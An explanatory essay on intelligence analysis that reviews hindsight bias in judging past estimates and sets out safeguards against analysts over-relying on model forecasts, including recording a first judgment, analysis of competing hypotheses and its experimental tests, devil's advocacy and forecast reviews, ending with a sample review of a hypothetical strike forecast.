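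Even a careful review can fail to compare the estimates that failed with those that succeeded. In December 1983 a panel of senior reviewers reported to the CIA's director on past estimates that had failed. The board quotes the panel's finding that each case involved a break with the past and an outcome that had looked unlikely. But an estimate that predicts continuity can fail only when there is a break, so the panel would have found this pattern however good the estimates were on average. The panel also blamed habits such as mirror-imaging and a preference for a single forecast. It would have had to check how common those habits were in successful estimates to know whether they caused the failures.

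Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and to judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it more probable than those he told nothing. This happened even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Similarly, when members of a commission read that Egyptian troops had brought bridging equipment to the canal, they find it hard to remember that Egypt had held large exercises there before, or that analysts also had reports that pointed to peace. Analysts who expected Saddam Hussein to bluff in 1990 look careless for the same reason.

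In May and August 1984, American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and called their statements to the contrary propaganda. In its 1990 report, the board accused the analysts of explaining away facts that did not fit, but admitted that its own confidence came partly from information that nobody had in 1984. If Miles is right, the analysts' conclusion was broadly correct and the board was misled. The board may still have been right to criticise the analysts' certainty, because they knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions.

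## Procedures that keep the analyst's judgment independent

Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* in September 2026, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe events and interpret them. An analyst who accepts a model's forecast without checking it delegates the interpretation again, perhaps without the policymaker's knowledge. The safeguards below are listed in the order an analyst would use them, and the first can only be done before the analyst sees the model's answer.

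### Record a judgment before seeing the model's

Before opening the model, the analyst writes down a probability and a few reasons for it. Suppose an analyst of the national strike writes down a 20% chance of repression, sees that the model gives 2.5%, and then reports 5%. A reviewer can see how much the model changed the analyst's estimate and ask what justified the change. Without a written record of the first estimate, the analyst may sincerely misremember having expected about 5% from the start.

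There is some evidence that this safeguard reduces over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates without spoiling the flavour. An AI adviser, which was sometimes wrong, suggested replacements. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with explanations alone, but did not eliminate it. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

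The participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. An agency that chooses its software by user satisfaction will therefore tend to remove the safeguard. If it makes the safeguard compulsory, busy analysts may enter any number to reach the next screen. Kulick and Davis imagine an air commander whose model requires almost a hundred probabilities about the enemy's reactions. The commander orders the staff to enter 0.2 for all of them, having once had a good result after doing so against a very different enemy.

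Asking analysts a question may irritate them less than imposing a delay. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry and colleagues, 2023), an AI system helped people judge whether the reasoning behind a statement was sound. People spotted more flawed reasoning when the system phrased its explanation as a question than when it told them the answer.

Committing to an answer first can also cause under-reliance. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, however, people who had committed to an answer still deferred too much.

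The record is useful even if it does not improve the current forecast. Once a service has enough cases, it can score the analysts' first judgments, the model's forecasts and the final judgments separately. If the final judgments score worse than the model's forecasts, analysts are overriding the model when they should not. If they score worse than the first judgments, consulting the model is making the analysts' judgments worse.

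### List the assumptions behind the output

In May 1998 India tested nuclear devices, and the CIA's director, George Tenet, told a senator that "we didn't have a clue". Skinner writes in *Qualitative Analysis for the Intelligence Community* that the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had campaigned on a promise to test, and that when it held office for less than two weeks in 1996, its leader immediately approved a test and American intelligence noticed the preparations. Admiral David Jeremiah, who investigated the failure, found that American officials had assumed the BJP would "behave as we behave". They expected a politician to make a promise in a campaign and decide against it once in office.

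An analyst who had written down "the BJP will drop its promise once it is in power" could have compared the statement with what happened in 1996. Skinner acknowledges that this looks easier in hindsight than it was. People also tend to leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to mention, and these often come from mirror-imaging. Somebody who knows the country but did not work on the model should therefore read the list of assumptions.

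For a probability network, the list of assumptions should give the numbers that affect the forecast most, where each came from, and how the forecast would change if it were wrong. For a persona model, it should include the leader's profile, the documents the system retrieved and the version of the language model. Compiling the list takes hours. A list of forty assumptions is little better than none, because the reader will not know which few matter. Ranking the assumptions by their effect on the forecast helps.

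The wording of a number can also affect how people use it. Kulick and Davis describe an experiment in which medical staff were told that a disease affects 0.1% of people and that a test for it wrongly gives 5% of healthy people a positive result. Nearly half thought a person who tested positive had a 95% chance of having the disease, when the right answer is about 2%. In a later version, people who read the same facts as counts of patients got it right. But other researchers dispute this finding, and Kulick and Davis warn that counts can also mislead. An expert's guess of 0.05 sounds like data when it is written as "in one crackdown out of twenty", so an analyst who uses that wording should add that the number doesn't come from a count of actual crackdowns.

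Decimal places can have the same effect. In another of their examples, a model predicts first-day losses of 3.04, 3.41 and 2.93 aircraft for three plans of attack. The model used standard values for the enemy's air defences because nobody had entered the data on crews and maintenance that would have improved them. The commander sees the precise figures and stops looking for more information. Kulick and Davis think that "about 3, 3½ and 3" would probably have led the commander to ask for the missing data.

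### State in advance what would count against the model

An analyst who trusts a model can usually find a harmless explanation for any one report, as Israeli analysts did in 1973. This is harder once the analyst has written down what the model rules out. A useful statement names an observation, a deadline for it to appear, and its probability both if the model is right and if it is wrong.

The experts' dispute in the strike model, over whether the chance that the leader leaves the organisers alone before a crackdown is 5% or 30%, shows how this works. Suppose the leader has carried out four earlier crackdowns and nobody has yet looked up how he treated the organisers. The two experts can agree on a test before anyone opens the files:

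| Earlier crackdowns in which he left organisers alone | Chance if 5% is right | Chance if 30% is right |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 81% | 24% |
| One | 17% | 41% |
| Two or more | 1.4% | 35% |

Two or more such cases would be about 25 times as likely under the second expert's number as under the first's, so the first expert should then give way. If there are none, the evidence favours the first expert, but only by a factor of about 3.4. If the experts agree on this beforehand, neither can later dismiss inconvenient cases as exceptions.

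The evidence for this safeguard comes mostly from psychology. Kulick and Davis cite research showing that people look for information that supports what they already think and ignore information that does not. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston gave people with strong views on the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime, one on each side. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not stop them from rating the study they agreed with more highly. Telling them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite worked much better. But the participants were reading about a familiar controversy, and nobody seems to have tried the instruction on analysts using an adversary model.

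A written test can also be wrong. If an adversary changes its methods, an analyst who watches only for the listed signs may miss new ones, so the list needs a scheduled date for revision.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, turned the search for contrary evidence into a formal method, which he called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, checking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports each one. The analyst then checks how far the result depends on a few items of evidence, reports the weaker hypotheses as well, and names future events that would change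 the conclusion.

Heuer's own example dates from 1993, when the United States bombed Iraq's intelligence headquarters and analysts had to judge whether Saddam Hussein would retaliate. A plus means consistent and a minus means inconsistent:

| Evidence | No retaliation | Minor terrorist acts | Major terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam says publicly that he will not retaliate | + | + | + |
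| No terrorist offensive during the 1991 war | + | + | − |
| Assumption: Iraq does not want another war with the US | + | + | − |
| More radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents | − | + | + |
| Iraqi embassies told to tighten security | − | + | + |
| Assumption: failing to retaliate would cost Saddam too much face | − | + | + |

The top row shows what Heuer most wanted to teach. A leader planning an attack might well deny it, so the denial is consistent with every hypothesis and does not help analysts choose between them. Analysts who consider one hypothesis at a time can easily count such evidence as support for the one they favour.

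The hypothesis of minor terrorist acts does best in the table because it has no minuses. It has none partly because it is vague, since hardly any report would be inconsistent with some small act of revenge somewhere. A vague hypothesis therefore has an advantage over a precise one.

Two of the six rows are also assumptions about how Saddam thinks. An analyst who took them from an adversary model would be partly testing the model against itself. Removing them leaves the hypotheses in the same order, but reduces the number of minuses from three to two for "no retaliation" and from two to one for "major attack".

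Counting minuses can also give the wrong answer. Suppose three items count against hypothesis A, but each is only 1.2 times as likely under hypothesis B. One item counts against B and is 20 times as likely under A. B has fewer minuses. But if the items are independent, the three weak ones together favour B by a factor of about 1.7 (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2), while the strong one favours A by a factor of 20. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, A has a probability of about 92%. Heuer told analysts to give the most telling items more weight and not to base their conclusion on the table alone, but his method has no rule for how much weight to give each item.

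### What happened when researchers tested it

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) reports an early experiment in which people investigated the explosion that killed 47 sailors on the battleship *Iowa* in 1989. ACH reduced the bias only among participants with no professional experience of intelligence analysis.

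The most direct test of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) used 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just taken a course in ACH and used it, while the other half worked however they liked. They had to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each of four tribes, and the problem included enough statistics to calculate the correct answers. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that the ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate overall. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), apparently reporting on the same experiment, found that the trained analysts skipped some of the steps. The evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and ACH may have made judgments less consistent.

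Mandel and colleagues got much better results by adjusting analysts' answers mathematically. Many analysts gave the four tribes probabilities that did not add up to 100%. If an analyst answers 30%, 40%, 20% and 50%, the total is 140%, and the simplest correction is to divide each figure by 1.4, which gives 21%, 29%, 14% and 36%. Making a similar correction and then averaging several analysts' answers reduced the average error by 61%. A computer can do this in less than a second, and analysts need no training for it.

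Whitesmith (2019) tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduces confirmation bias or the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence seen first or last, and found no significant benefit for either. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared ACH with a step-by-step version of Bayes' rule. Neither method made people more accurate, which suggests that applying Bayes' rule by hand may not improve an analyst's accuracy.

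Defenders of ACH can reasonably reply that the trained analysts had only just learned the method and did not follow it fully, so the results may reflect the course more than ACH itself. The problem also supplied the hypotheses, so the experiment did not test whether ACH helps analysts think of ones that others have missed, which may be its main benefit. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote the standard handbook of structured techniques, value them largely because they put an analyst's reasoning on paper, where colleagues can challenge it. A RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found that intelligence publications using structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than others did. The review could not show that the techniques were the cause, because analysts may use them mainly on questions that already have many possible outcomes.

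But skipped steps are a poor excuse for a method meant for busy people. If analysts fresh from a course do not follow all of it, analysts with a deadline will probably follow less. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock raised a more general problem in 2018, which is that a technique for reducing overconfidence will harm the judgment of analysts who are already too cautious. Kulick and Davis likewise warn against assuming that a bias matters in a particular job just because it appears in laboratories.

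An analyst can still use the table to find out which evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses. The probabilities should come from somewhere else.

### Mark which reports already reflect the model's output

Suppose the strike model gives repression a 2.5% chance. A daily summary says that repression looks unlikely, and an embassy repeats this in a cable. A search program then finds the cable and gives it to a persona model, which says in the leader's voice that he will wait. The analyst now seems to have four sources, but all of them go back to one report about the strike's organisers. To prevent this kind of circular evidence, the analyst can give every report one of three labels:

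- independent, if its source did not know the model's forecast;
- requested, if somebody collected it because the model ranked the subject as important;
- derived, if it repeats or builds on the model's output.

Derived reports should not change the forecast. Requested reports are real evidence, but their number can mislead. If the model ranks the organisers above the army, collectors will send twenty reports about the organisers and two about the army, so the army will seem quiet.

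Similarly, Pfaff proposes requiring analysts who use generative AI to separate its contributions from their own and describe the prompts they used. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that the alternatives an analyst considered and the doubts about sources usually do not accompany the finished report. It proposes a searchable log of the analysis that others can audit, and argues that AI tools make such a log practical.

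The label is easy to add when a report first arrives but hard to reconstruct later. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, since an agency that protects a source by hiding where a report came from also hides that two reports have the same origin. No experiment has tested labels like these on analysts, but the study by Karvetski and colleagues suggests that analysts need this kind of help, because neither ACH nor Bayes' rule helped people handle related pieces of evidence.

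### Have someone argue the rival case

After the 1973 war, Israeli Military Intelligence created a small office to argue against its prevailing assessments, nicknamed with an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that roughly means "the opposite is more likely". CIA director William Colby wanted something similar in Washington. *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes how his proposal did not lead to an office or a standing procedure, though its lessons encouraged later efforts. The Israeli office still existed in October 2023, when an attack again surprised Israel.

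A devil's advocate is supposed to stop a group from settling on one model without hearing the case against it. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate criticise a plan than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. But real disagreement works better than assigned disagreement. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate, who led others to think up more arguments for the view they already held. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied groups of employees and managers choosing what to read before a business decision, and found that groups that really disagreed looked at both sides more evenly than groups with an appointed advocate.

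A service should therefore look for an analyst who believes the rival model and let that person make the case for it. In the strike example, the expert who chose 30% would be the obvious candidate. If everyone agrees, an appointed advocate is probably better than nothing, although Davis and Arquilla thought building a second model was even better.

Sincere critics can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outsiders, Team B, write its own assessment of Soviet strategic aims. The government had chosen members who already thought the agency was too relaxed about Moscow. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that many. In 2011 the National Counterterrorism Center had a small team re-examine the CIA's evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. One member put the chance as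 low as 40%, well below the estimates of the CIA's leading analysts on the case, but bin Laden was there. One case cannot show who judged the evidence better, but it illustrates how a sceptical review can make a correct forecast look weaker.

The CIA's Red Cell, which Tenet created just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had the looser task of thinking of what the rest of the agency had not. According to an account on the blog Isegoria, the agency chose its members for their analytical ability, creativity and unusual ways of thinking. They included junior and senior analysts, an officer who ran spies and an analyst from the National Security Agency. They wrote three-page memos with titles like "The View from Usama's Cave", in which they speculated about what bin Laden might be thinking. Some senior analysts resented having non-experts question their work, and others later admitted to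 envying the Red Cell's freedom. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the early group was "way too masculine and way too white", and so lacked perspectives from the developing world. A team whose members think alike in this way is likely to have trouble detecting mirror-imaging.

The Red Cell has survived for a long time, and its veterans still promote its approach. Robert Ovelmen, who became its co-chief soon after the attacks, co-wrote The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026), which draws lessons from the group. But survival is weak evidence that the group improved forecasts, and nobody can check this from public records. Scoring its memos as forecasts would be unfair anyway, because a memo about an attack with a 5% chance of happening can be useful even if the attack never comes. The agency could instead count how often a memo led analysts to change an assumption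 or ask for new intelligence.

### Review past forecasts

A service cannot know whether analysts trust a model too much or too little until it compares old forecasts with what happened. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but they were underconfident, so their probabilities were too close to 50%. This could be corrected by adjusting the probabilities. If a service had assumed its analysts were overconfident, as the inquiries into famous failures suggest, and adjusted for that, it would have made their forecasts worse.

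A review should include successes and false alarms, and start from what analysts wrote at the time. Kulick and Davis describe a commander whose aircraft drop a single bomb on a depot, after which the enemy flees the whole district. The commander comes to believe the enemy's flight was predictable and plans the next day's attacks accordingly, without asking why the enemy left.

Short runs of success are just as misleading. Kulick and Davis also imagine a new aircraft that is expected to fail on 5% to 10% of its sorties and survives its first three. The chance of surviving all three is 86% at a 5% failure rate and 73% at a 10% rate, so the result gives hardly any reason to prefer the lower figure. Similarly, three quiet months in which a model has been right give an analyst hardly any reason to trust it more.

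Asking reviewers to imagine many other outcomes can increase hindsight bias instead of reducing it, so asking for two is safer. In 2002 Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people who knew how a historical conflict had ended to list ways it could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten found this difficult, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable.

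Reviews are a small burden compared with a surprise attack, but they take years, and analysts who expect punishment for wrong forecasts will write vaguer ones. *Studies in Intelligence* has long urged agencies to learn more from their mistakes. W. argued in *The Limits of Prediction* that agencies should change their cultures in light of past forecasts. Pfaff wants audit logs and after-action reviews for AI-generated judgments that turn out to be wrong.

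### Keeping the safeguards when time is short

All this takes time, and much of the recent professional debate is about whether analysts still have it. Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo*, published in September 2026 alongside Martin's article, that digital platforms reward speed and easy-to-read results. Over time, he argues, this makes it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or to hold back when they do not know. The damage rarely shows up as an immediate error, so nobody notices it in one day's reports. Edmondson recommends making what he calls "posture choice" explicit. For a forecast based on a model, that could mean stating at the top whether it is a quick reading of the output or a judgment the analyst has tested.

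Schlickenmaier, in the same group of articles, has the opposite worry, that the agencies will change too slowly. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* argues that speed and careful method are compatible, even for army units preparing for local battles, because intuition is most vulnerable to bias when nobody checks it. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* warns, however, that formal standards may become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", with analysts filling in forms to show they have followed the rules.

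An analyst with only an hour can record a first judgment, label the reports and name one observation that would count against the model, which together might take ten minutes. The analyst can save ACH and a full rival case for questions where a mistake would be very harmful. The experiments give little reason to think that skipping ACH makes the analysis worse.

### A review of the strike forecast

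Suppose a reviewer receives the sample judgment on the strike, in which the analyst sees "almost no chance" of repression, based on the network's 2.5%. "Question" means the analyst must answer before publication, and "send back" means part of the work needs redoing.

| What the reviewer asks | What the reviewer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Is the arithmetic correct? | Updating the starting 24.1% on the report gives 2.5% | Accept |
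| Did anyone make a separate judgment first? | The experts built the tables together in front of one screen | Send back: get an estimate from an analyst who has not seen the forecast |
| Does the text state the main assumption? | It says he would act against the organisers before using force, and what follows if not | Accept |
| Where does the 5% in the table come from? | One expert's estimate, while another says 30% | Question: what did he do before earlier crackdowns? |
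| Does the forecast include the leader's personality? | The text does not say | Question: could the first tables already reflect it? |
| What would count against the model? | Reports of troops moving towards the capital, with no number or date | Send back: say how many troops, and by when |
| Is the report on the organisers independent? | The text calls it reliable but does not say who supplied it | Question: had the source seen the forecast? |
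| Has anyone argued the rival case? | Nobody has made the case that he is leaving the organisers free until his troops are ready | Send back: ask the expert who said 30% |
| Has the model forecast well before? | The team built it after the strike had ended | Accept as an illustration; send back any claim that it predicted the outcome |

The reviewer would also send back the phrase "almost no chance". The network gives a probability of 2.5%, 5.2%, 13% or 25%, depending on how the analyst settles the questions about the table and the leader's personality. Under Directive 203, the lowest figure is "almost no chance", the middle two are "very unlikely" and the highest is "unlikely". Until somebody looks up the earlier crackdowns, the report should give the whole range and the two judgments that produce it.
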